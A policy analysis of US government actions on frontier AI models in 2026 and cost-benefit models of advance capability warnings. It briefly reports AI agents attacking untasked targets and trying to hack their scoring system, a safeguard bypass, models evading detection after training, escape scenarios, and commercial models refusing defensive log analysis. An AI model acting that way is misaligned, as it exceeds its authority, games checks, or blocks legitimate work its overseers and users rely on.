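Anthropic did not need permission to switch on its own biological safeguards, but it takes a government to make an unwilling company withhold a model, or to prepare a whole country's hospitals and power companies for one. In June 2026 the US government showed that it could act within days. It forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The government did not publish its evidence or the standard it applied, so outsiders could not tell how serious the danger was or what would prompt the next intervention.

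### An order that asked for 30 days

President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. It came eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and, like that announcement, focuses on hacking. According to the law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, agencies must build a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities and decide how capable a model has to be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, whom the government helps to select.

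The 30 days appear to be a compromise rather than an estimate of how long the work takes. A May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

The order also states that it does not create mandatory licensing. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the president could not have imposed licensing by executive order anyway, because the order cites no existing law that would allow it and Congress had not passed a new one.

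### The withdrawal of 12 June

Ten days later the Commerce Department used a different power. Export-control law lets it tell a single company, by letter, that it needs a licence for a particular product. Its letter to Anthropic required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign staff, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the use of this power on AI models unprecedented.

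Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, days after publicly releasing Fable 5. It could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, as Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters.

Public knowledge of the evidence comes mostly from Anthropic. The company said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* that the letter gave no details of the security concern, but that it understood officials had learned of a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic thought this was at most a narrow weakness that would not unlock the model in general, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the government did not publish the letter. Jeffrey Kessler,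 who runs the export-control bureau, later told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

In late June the department let specific trusted partners use the models again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. DW reports that Anthropic agreed to work with the government on a protocol, but Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* says it was unclear what had changed officials' minds. Anthropic may have fixed a serious weakness, or officials may have concluded that the weakness was minor. Without knowing which, outsiders can't tell whether the warning was correct or a false alarm.

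The harm is also hard to quantify. Anthropic's customers lost access to its best models for 18 days, and foreign customers learned that Washington could cut them off overnight. Security teams that relied on Mythos 5 lost roughly an eighth of their head start, because an open-weight model matched it about five months after Mythos 5's release. Mythos Preview and Anthropic's other models stayed available, which limited the damage.

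The decision depended on how much harm the weakness could do, which Anthropic disputed. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the suspension cost $250 million in all, and that criminals using the weakness would have raised the worldwide cost of cybercrime, about $500 billion a year, by 10 percent for those 18 days. The loss would have been about $2.5 billion, so the suspension was worthwhile if officials thought this loss was at least 10 percent likely. If criminals would have raised the cost by only 1 percent, the suspension would barely have broken even, and only if officials had been certain of the increase.

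### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI released its next models, the GPT-5.6 series, first to a small number of organisations that the government had vetted. *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by the risk-intelligence company RANE, reports that OpenAI confirmed this on 26 June, after leaks. OpenAI said it did not want this kind of process to become the norm, but thought cooperating was the best way to get the models to everyone else.

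The reported reasons were general. Thomas and colleagues mention a fear that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere could misuse advanced models. OpenAI lost some sales and its customers had to wait, but limiting a release in advance usually does less damage than withdrawing a model later, because few businesses depend on it yet. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues warn companies in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that reviews could still delay tools they are counting on.

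### What officials can do in a month

Whether 30 days is enough depends on how much time remains after testing and deciding. The table assumes two weeks of testing, about what METR needs, and one week for officials to decide.

| Length of government access | Days left to act |
|---|---|
| 14 days, as some in the industry wanted | −7 |
| 30 days, as in the signed order | 9 |
| 90 days, as in the May draft | 69 |

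In nine days, officials could brief banks and power companies, or ask the developer to strengthen its safeguards. They could not get much software repaired, because even one serious flaw typically takes two weeks to fix. A hospital group that needs 18 months to replace its systems would have barely started.

Thirty days is therefore enough to decide who should get a model first, but not to prepare the country for it. Most of the preparation has to happen later, while trusted partners have the model and before an open-weight model catches up. Open-weight models have recently taken 4 to 7 months to catch up in hacking, so an extra month adds about 14 to 25 percent to that time. The extra month is also worth less than the later months, because only the government and the developer can use it.

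A review before release also misses what a company does with a model internally. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their strongest internal models can no longer be safely released. A company could keep such a model to itself and still use it to build a stronger one.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed on 30 November that Congress limit how fast AI can improve AI. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help develop the next one. He also wants compulsory risk assessments, outside audits, evaluators working inside the companies, and government power to block training or release.

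The longer wait would allow slower tests. The laboratory phase of the 2025 trial of biology novices took eight weeks. That would just fit into 60 days if the organisers had recruited everyone beforehand, but their analysis took months more. A 90-day wait would give evaluators about one doubling time, on the fastest of METR's trends, to study each major model. But the wait would give hospitals and software maintainers no early access, so it would supplement a review before release, not replace it.

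Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait for itself. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company now waits 14 days before using a frontier-advancing model for research on future models. That leaves time for a quick test but not for acting on the result. Anthropic has also postponed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, which Amodei calls "very substantial" when American competitors are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that waits alone can lose its lead, so he wants a law that binds all of them. He still opposes stopping AI development altogether, partly because he fears authoritarian states would get ahead.

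### Regulatory capture and secret standards

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use regulation to keep out smaller ones. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of such rules, while businesses that build many small custom models cannot. He also objects to a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations to train a model. That is about a hundredth of what the leading models use, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

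This criticism is fair when applied to audits and inspections with such a low threshold, but weak when applied to the 60 to 90 day wait, which would mainly slow the leading companies and give others a chance to catch up. Raising the threshold would spare small companies, but more efficient training would let dangerous models fall below it. Safety advocates are particularly concerned about small open-weight models.

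A threshold based on tested ability would avoid the dilemma if people could agree on the tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews OpenAI's proposed framework for regulating the most advanced models. It finds that the provisions for overriding state laws are far more developed than the measurement methods, thresholds and assessment bodies.

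Other critics accept that the government should be able to block a dangerous model but object to how it did so in June. Amodei had himself called for compulsory testing, like that for aircraft, in an earlier essay. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the June intervention the worst form of licensing, because officials stepped in after release and without consistent rules. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the order, though voluntary, had made approval compulsory in practice.

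The government reportedly completed its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In November, The Information reported that the government was still refusing to release details.

Keeping the test questions secret helps prevent developers from training a model to pass them and attackers from learning what to try. These reasons do not apply to the threshold, the deadline for a decision or the appeal process. If these were public, a developer could prepare its safeguards before finishing a model, and a hospital could find out what it means when the government holds a model back.

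### Deciding on the response before the warning

Several proposals would settle in advance who hears about a dangerous capability and what they do. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), by O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, proposes a clearing house modelled on how security researchers report software flaws. Developers and outside testers would send it evidence that a model can do something dangerous. Its staff would check the evidence and pass important reports to the agencies able to respond, such as cyber security officials if the model can break into networks. A clearing house would have given other agencies a chance to examine the weakness behind the June letter.

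The June order called for a clearing house with a similar name but a narrower job. As Hayes and colleagues describe it, it is due by 2 July and coordinates AI-assisted searches for software flaws, checks the findings and helps distribute fixes to hospitals, banks and utilities. This could ease the shortage of people that slowed Project Glasswing. But it deals with individual flaws, whereas a report that a model is about to make such flaws easy to find would be useful earlier.

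Emergency planning covers what to do if prevention fails. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines how well the federal government could handle three cases: a model that escapes human control, a foreign power that steals a model, and users who get past a public model's safeguards to develop a biological weapon. The last is closest to the concern reported in June. Officials with a plan for it could have asked Anthropic to block one kind of request, or to limit access to customers it had already verified, before resorting to an order that shut out everyone.

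A more specific approach attaches a response to each threshold. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Karnofsky describes promises of the form "if a model can do this, we will take these precautions". Anthropic's rule for biological safeguards is one example. The weakness is that the company making the promise also judges whether it has crossed the threshold, and can rewrite the promise. On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits that would require laboratories to prove their safeguards work before passing each new level of ability.

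A government could make similar commitments about AI, as forecast-based financing programs do for floods. For example, it could decide now that if a model can break into a typical hospital network unaided, the developer must restrict access for 90 days while an emergency fund pays hospitals to install updates.

| Proposal | What existed by late 2026 | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing house | A federal order to create one for software flaws | A duty to report dangerous capabilities |
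| Incident reporting | A California law, and an agreed US–China channel | A national requirement |
| Emergency planning | Federal guidance on sharing information about AI-related cyberattacks | A public plan for other AI emergencies |
| Responses tied to thresholds | Companies' own policies | Public commitments by the government |

The California law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The largest developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries are the nearest thing to a compulsory capability report, but the law does not specify what the office should do with them.

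On 29 September Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a voluntary accord. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that the companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and board committees to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". These steps may improve warnings, but they do not commit the government to act on them.

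### Would an accident bring action?

Some people expect governments to act only after AI causes visible harm. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has said the head of a leading AI company told him it would take a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl to make them act. Past disasters give this view some support. Five months after the Chernobyl accident in 1986, governments adopted a treaty requiring countries to notify each other of nuclear accidents. In 1937 a poisonous medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 Americans, and about eight months later Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them.

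But reformers had been trying to pass a new drug law since 1933, and the deaths persuaded Congress to pass a bill that was already largely written. An AI accident would be more likely to lead to a good law if legislators had already agreed on thresholds, tests and an agency to run them.

Soares, in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change the Picture Much* (2022), expects much less. He points out that governments did not ban research that makes viruses more dangerous even after COVID-19 killed millions of people. The comparison is imperfect because scientists still dispute whether the virus came from a laboratory. The United States did restrict funding for such research in May 2025, five years after the pandemic began.

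People may also draw the wrong lesson from an accident. In *How We Could Stumble into AI Catastrophe* (2023), Karnofsky worries that companies will respond to early misbehaviour by training models until they no longer see it, which could teach the models to avoid getting caught. Officials could treat an accident as one company's mistake, or as a reason to build stronger AI before China does.

The United States had a small test of these predictions in 2026. A group of AI agents attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack and tried to hack the system scoring their work, in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) reports that Amodei gave two reasons for his September call to slow down: this incident, and that AI had begun to speed up its own development. The heads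 of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI backed him.

The government's response was weaker. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks said of the fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic." *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate but unlikely to do so quickly. Eleven weeks after Amodei's call, VandeHei and Allen reported no new laws. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, has argued that voluntary company reports are not enough, and that the government needs mandatory incident reports and a defined response in place before the next major incident.

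This accident was mild, and a deadly one might have moved Congress faster. But the government had acted more forcefully in June, without any accident, because one department already had a power it could use. Passing a new law takes longer. If Congress took eight months to respond to an AI accident, as it did to the poisonings of 1937, models' time horizons would grow about four- to sixfold in the meantime on METR's two faster trends. Legislators would have to write the law for models more capable than the one that caused the accident.

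## An estimate for AI, and where the comparison with disasters fails

Using illustrative figures, five months' warning of an AI capability that could do $100 billion of avoidable damage is worth about $3 billion if defenders work fairly fast, and nothing if they work at a third of that speed. Earlier cases also suggest that how fast defenders respond matters as much as how much warning they get.

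| Case | Lead time | What people could do | Benefit | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floods, Susquehanna homes | Over 24 hours | Move belongings | Modelled: 30% less damage | Assumes everyone acts |
| Floods, Germany | At least an hour | Move belongings, protect the building | Measured: about a fifth less damage for some | Only people who knew what to do gained |
| US hurricanes | One to three days | Board up, evacuate | Estimated from damage records: 19% lower cost | Measures accuracy, not extra time |
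| California earthquakes | Seconds | Take cover, slow trains | Modelled: over 50 lives in 30 years | No warning near the epicentre |
| Tsunami of 2004, distant coasts | Two hours or more | Walk inland | None: about 60,000 died | No warning system |
| COVID-19, England | One week more | Lock down sooner | Modelled: 23,000 fewer deaths by July 2020 | People had to accept a lockdown early |
| US tornadoes | About 15 minutes | Shelter | Estimated from casualty records: over 40% fewer injuries at some lead times | Some homes have no safe shelter |
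| Mudflow at Armero | Five weeks | Evacuate the town | None: over 20,000 died | No order to leave |
| Famine in Somalia | Eleven months | Buy and deliver food | Little: 258,000 died | Donors waited for proof |
| AI and hacking, 2026 | Just under five months | Repair software | Measured: about twice as many flaws disclosed; effect on attacks unclear | Repair was slower than discovery |
| AI and biology, 2025 | About a year | Block dangerous answers | Modelled: about $700 million a month if the models were dangerous | They probably were not |

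These benefits are in different units, and the modelled ones often assume that people respond better than they do. But the benefit depends on more than lead time. Donors had eleven months of warning before the famine in Somalia and did little. In England's first wave of COVID-19, acting a week earlier could have roughly halved deaths.

### A simple model of an AI warning

Suppose evaluators warn that AI models will soon be able to do something dangerous. The warning is right with probability q, meaning that the capability does spread and would do avoidable damage L to people who had not prepared. The people who receive the warning act on it with probability r, and acting costs C whether or not the warning is right. If they have t months, they remove the share 1 − e^(−t/τ) of the loss. The net value of the warning is

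qrL(1 − e^(−t/τ)) − rC

This is the cost-loss model in which the avoidable loss grows with lead time. The quantity τ measures how slowly people build defences. After τ months, they have removed about 63 percent of the loss. They remove about 8 percent of the remaining loss each month when τ is 12 months, and a little under 3 percent when it is 36 months.

The example below uses invented figures: q = 0.3, r = 0.5, L = $100 billion, C = $4 billion and t = 5. By Anthropic's rough estimate of the worldwide cost of cybercrime, an extra $100 billion would raise that cost by 20 percent for one year.

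| | τ = 12 | τ = 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the loss removed in five months | 34% | 13% |
| Expected saving | $5.11 billion | $1.95 billion |
| Expected cost of responding | $2.00 billion | $2.00 billion |
| Net value | $3.11 billion | −$0.05 billion |

The net value is positive if the warning is likely enough to be right. The response rate r does not affect whether it is positive, because r multiplies both the saving and the cost. Responding is worthwhile above a probability of about 12 percent when τ is 12, and above about 31 percent when τ is 36. Slow defenders therefore need more reliable warnings than fast ones, although they also need to start earliest.

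The model probably overstates the saving by assuming that people would do nothing without a warning. British flood victims who received no warning still saved almost half of what they could have moved. The smooth curve also suits software maintenance better than building a vaccine factory, because maintainers can repair the worst flaws first and get some benefit every week, whereas the factory protects nobody until it is finished.

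Nobody has measured τ for AI threats, and the available evidence is inconsistent. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses an industry estimate that software companies take about 63 days on average to deal with a known flaw. That would make τ about two months and raise the net value to almost $12 billion.

Anthropic's public ledger of software flaws suggests much slower progress. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 fixes among the 7,349 findings Anthropic had made public by early November. At that pace, τ would be almost twenty years. That estimate is far too high, because the ledger misses many fixes and Anthropic had published most of the findings only since September.

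The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports Anthropic's figure of at least 129,000 verified flaws from Project Glasswing between April and July, but that count doesn't measure how quickly flaws are repaired. τ could plausibly be anywhere from a few months to a few years, and the warning can be worth billions or nothing within that range.

### One more month, or a faster response?

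Differentiating the net value with respect to t gives the value of a little more lead time:

(qrL/τ)e^(−t/τ)

Each month of warning is worth less than the one before. When τ is 12, the first month saves $1.2 billion, the sixth saves $0.79 billion and the twenty-fifth saves $0.16 billion. The next table compares adding a sixth month with other ways of improving on the example.

| Improvement | Gain if τ = 12 | Gain if τ = 36 |
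|---|---|---|
| A sixth month of warning | $0.79 billion | $0.36 billion |
| Building defences twice as fast | $3.37 billion | $1.69 billion |
| A 40 percent chance of being right, up from 30 | $1.70 billion | $0.65 billion |
| A 60 percent response rate, up from 50 | $0.62 billion | −$0.01 billion |

Persuading more people to respond achieves nothing if they are too slow for the response to be worthwhile. But a faster response can substitute for a longer warning, and vice versa, because speed and lead time affect the result only through the ratio t/τ. Extending the warning from five months to six is worth exactly as much as cutting τ by a sixth, from 12 months to 10 or from 36 to 30. Cutting τ from 36 months to 12 is worth about $3.2 billion, the same as extending the warning from five months to 15.

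Ten more months of warning would be hard to get, because open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking ability by only 4 to 7 months. Paying software maintainers or helping hospitals install updates looks more achievable. It would also speed up the response to every later warning and to attacks nobody foresaw, whereas an extra month's notice of one model's abilities helps only with that model.

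Which of the two is better value still depends on their prices. A $10 million test that brings a warning forward by a month would be excellent value. But after evaluators have run the cheap tests, gaining more time usually requires delaying a release, which reduces the developer's sales and keeps a useful product from its customers.

Landolt and colleagues include that cost in a game-theory model of a developer, an attacker and a defender who is trying to fix software. In their model, the best delay before public release is 168 days when the software has two flaws, and about half that when it has one. The 168-day figure is close to the actual head start in 2026, but this is weak support for the model because its attack and repair speeds come from a panel of experts simulated by a language model, and Landolt and colleagues chose the cost of delay themselves.

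### How AI differs from a natural hazard

The model so far would suit a slow-moving flood as well as an AI system. The next table changes one assumption at a time to reflect ways AI differs from a flood. Values are in billions of dollars.

| Changed assumption | τ = 12 | τ = 36 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | −0.1 |
| The warning has a 10 percent chance of being right | −0.3 | −1.4 |
| It has a 60 percent chance of being right | 8.2 | 1.9 |
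| A third of the prevented damage happens elsewhere instead | 1.4 | −0.7 |
| The head start varies, with an average of five months | 2.4 | −0.2 |
| Publicity shortens the head start to four months | 2.3 | −0.4 |
| The developer delays the release by three months | 5.3 | 1.0 |
| The model lets defenders work twice as fast | 6.5 | 1.6 |
| The avoidable loss is $1 trillion | 49 | 17 |

Analysts have no long record of AI disasters from which to estimate q or L, so the estimate could be too high or too low. *When is it important that open weight models aren't released*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, guesses that open-weight models able to help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year on average. The expert forecasts behind the $700 million a month in the first table imply about 850 deaths a year. The two estimates rest on different assumptions, but they would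 be unlikely to differ a hundredfold if analysts had a long record of attacks.

Records of ordinary crime are of limited use for estimating harm from AI-enabled attacks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) estimates this harm as a fraction of existing attacks, but acknowledges that the number of attacks may come to depend on what AI can do rather than on how many criminals there are. Compulsory incident reports, such as those California requires, could gradually improve these estimates.

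**Attackers adapt.** Unlike a flood, a criminal who finds one company well protected can attack another. This makes a warning less valuable if it reaches only some of the possible victims. A warning that leads to broad protection could be worth more. In the model in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), attackers' abilities grow more slowly when they have fewer targets to exploit, and shrink if prevention is strong enough.

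Attackers can also cut the head start short by stealing the model, copying it or finding a substitute. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, works out the chance that selected defenders finish their work before attackers find a substitute and before a public release after W years. If defenders finish at an average rate of d per year and attackers succeed at a rate of s, the chance is

d/(d + s) × (1 − e^(−(d + s)W))

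Suppose defenders need two years on average and attackers three months, so d is 0.5 and s is 4. A one-year head start then gives defenders an 11 percent chance of finishing first, and an unlimited head start barely raises that chance. Postponing the public release achieves almost nothing if attackers have a much faster route to the same capability.

**Announcements can speed up imitation.** Rival developers learn from a public warning that a capability is possible, and criminals learn that it is worth having. The LessWrong essay acknowledges that discussing AI-enabled bioterrorism could make potential terrorists more aware of it. This lowers the value of a warning by more than the table shows, because harm that starts a month sooner also lasts a month longer. If the $100 billion is a year's damage, one more month adds about $8 billion when the warning is right, or $2.5 billion on average.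 That would cancel roughly all of the remaining gain when τ is 12. Telling defenders privately avoids some of this harm but leaves everyone else unprepared.

**AI developers build the hazard they warn about.** Unlike a meteorologist tracking a hurricane, an AI developer can withhold a dangerous model. This raises the value of finding the danger early, before subtracting the losses caused by delay. But Commey points out that a foreign intelligence service may be able to steal a withheld model when a small hospital cannot, so withholding it can delay defenders more than the most capable attackers.

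Commey compared four release policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing the model's parameters with safeguards was best in 44 percent of them, giving selected defenders early access in 31 percent, and keeping the model closed in 18 percent. The share for the closed model ranged from 8 to 32 percent when he narrowed or widened the assumptions. The results show that delay is not always the safer choice, but the percentages are not probabilities, because nobody has measured most of the inputs.

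Developers may also benefit from their own warnings. A warning can justify keeping a model closed, which protects subscription revenue whether or not it makes anyone safer. Outsiders should therefore give more weight to warnings that reduce a company's sales than to those that increase them.

Testing can also cause harm. Commey reports that OpenAI traced the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face to internal tests of hacking ability, which it had run with reduced safeguards. C should include the cost of such accidents as well as the cost of the response.

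**Defenders can use the same model.** This makes a warning more valuable when it comes with early access, as in Project Glasswing. It also means some estimates of L are too high. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, for example, counts the harm from attackers' use of AI but sets the benefit to defenders at zero. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that the spread of a capability does not alone determine which side gains, because attack and defence may depend on different skills.

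By Landolt and colleagues' figures, a new model helps defenders more if they get it before attackers do. If both sides have Claude Mythos Preview, an attacker needs about seven weeks on average to find a flaw and build an exploit. A defender needs about ten weeks to find the flaw, write and test a fix, and release it, and users take up to nine more weeks to install it. If the attacker has only the older Claude Opus 4.6, the attack takes almost 12 weeks, so a defender with Mythos Preview releases the fix first. In their simulations, giving both sides steadily better models reduced the defender's losses by 4 percent, while giving the newest one to the defender alone reduced them by 28 percent.

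Safeguards can take away some of that advantage. After the break-in, Hugging Face's staff asked commercial AI models to help analyse more than 17,000 records of what the attacker had done. The models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the work with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which they ran on their own computers.

**Some losses are permanent.** Nobody can recall a published model or bring back the victims of an epidemic, whereas a company can restore deleted files from a backup. Permanence raises L and makes it riskier to wait for proof. If the avoidable loss were $1 trillion and the response still cost $4 billion, acting would be worthwhile if the warning's chance of being right were above about 1 percent for τ = 12, or about 3 percent for τ = 36.

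### What it is worth to reduce the risk of catastrophe

For the largest losses, economists usually start with what people would pay to lower the risk. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply ordinary cost-benefit analysis to disasters that would kill at least 5 billion people. They put the chance of such a disaster from AI, engineered pandemics or nuclear war at about 1.85 percent over the next decade, relying mainly on estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord.

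They propose precautions for the United States that would cost less than $400 billion over that decade, and judge that these would lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. They value that reduction in four steps.

1. Such a disaster would kill at least five-ninths of humanity, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
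3. At $7 million per life, the low end of the range that the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting by 7 percent a year for ten years leaves $646 billion.

With these cautious values, the precautions break even if they lower the risk by about 0.06 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is a better estimate. If they also use a higher value per life and a lower discount rate, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost. But the size of the reduction is their judgement. They ask readers to imagine a large set of worlds that fit the evidence, and argue that the precautions would prevent a disaster in at least one in a thousand of them.

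In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) considers only the risk that AI causes human extinction. He starts from COVID-19, which posed a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent and during which Americans gave up about 4 percent of a year's output. His main example assumes a 1 percent chance of extinction within ten years. It also assumes that spending could remove at most half of that risk, and that spending a full year's national output would achieve half of that maximum reduction.

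If each life is valued at $10 million, the optimal spending in Jones's model is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. He also ran 10 million simulations with other assumptions. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations. It was at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of them. Gilson (2026) puts 1 percent of GDP at more than $310 billion a year.

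The 15.8 percent seems too high on Jones's own assumptions. Over ten years, the spending comes to about $134,000 per person, but it lowers the risk only from 1 percent to 0.67 percent, which is worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million per life. The March 2025 version of the model appears to count only one year of lost consumption, although the spending lasts ten years. If it counted all ten, the first dollar would buy about 40 cents' worth of safety, and the best policy in the main example would be to spend nothing. A higher risk, cheaper precautions or concern for future generations could still justify large sums.

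The cost of reducing the risk therefore matters at least as much as the value of life. In Jones's main example, lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points costs about a third of a year's GDP (roughly $10 trillion). Shulman and Thornley expect the same reduction to cost $400 billion or less. Their estimate covers more kinds of disaster, so the two figures need not match, but neither is based on measurements of how much precautions reduce risk.

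### Why willingness to pay is not the value of a warning

A warning lowers the risk only if somebody then takes a precaution that works, even if people would pay a great deal for a lower risk. In Jones's model, people can value their lives highly and still do best to spend nothing on reducing the risk, because the spending would reduce it too little. If nobody knows how to make a dangerous AI system safe, learning of the danger a year sooner is worth only what people can achieve with a year of research or delay.

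Shulman and Thornley's $646 billion is also the value of a whole package. It includes a Nucleic Acid Observatory, a network that would monitor water for signs of new biological threats and cost about $122 billion over ten years. It also includes vaccines, protective equipment and up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance. The total doesn't show how much the observatory would add, because an early alarm is worth more when a vaccine is nearly ready, just as a cyclone warning is worth more when there are shelters.

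The value of a warning depends on how much further the risk falls because people heard it. Suppose reducing the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion. Suppose also that an AI warning has a 30 percent chance of being right and a 50 percent chance of leading to action, and that acting on a correct warning lowers the risk by 0.01 percentage points. The warning is then worth about $9.7 billion, before subtracting the cost of the response. If the action lowers the risk by only 0.001 points, the warning is worth less than $1 billion, and if people would have taken the same action anyway, it is worth nothing.
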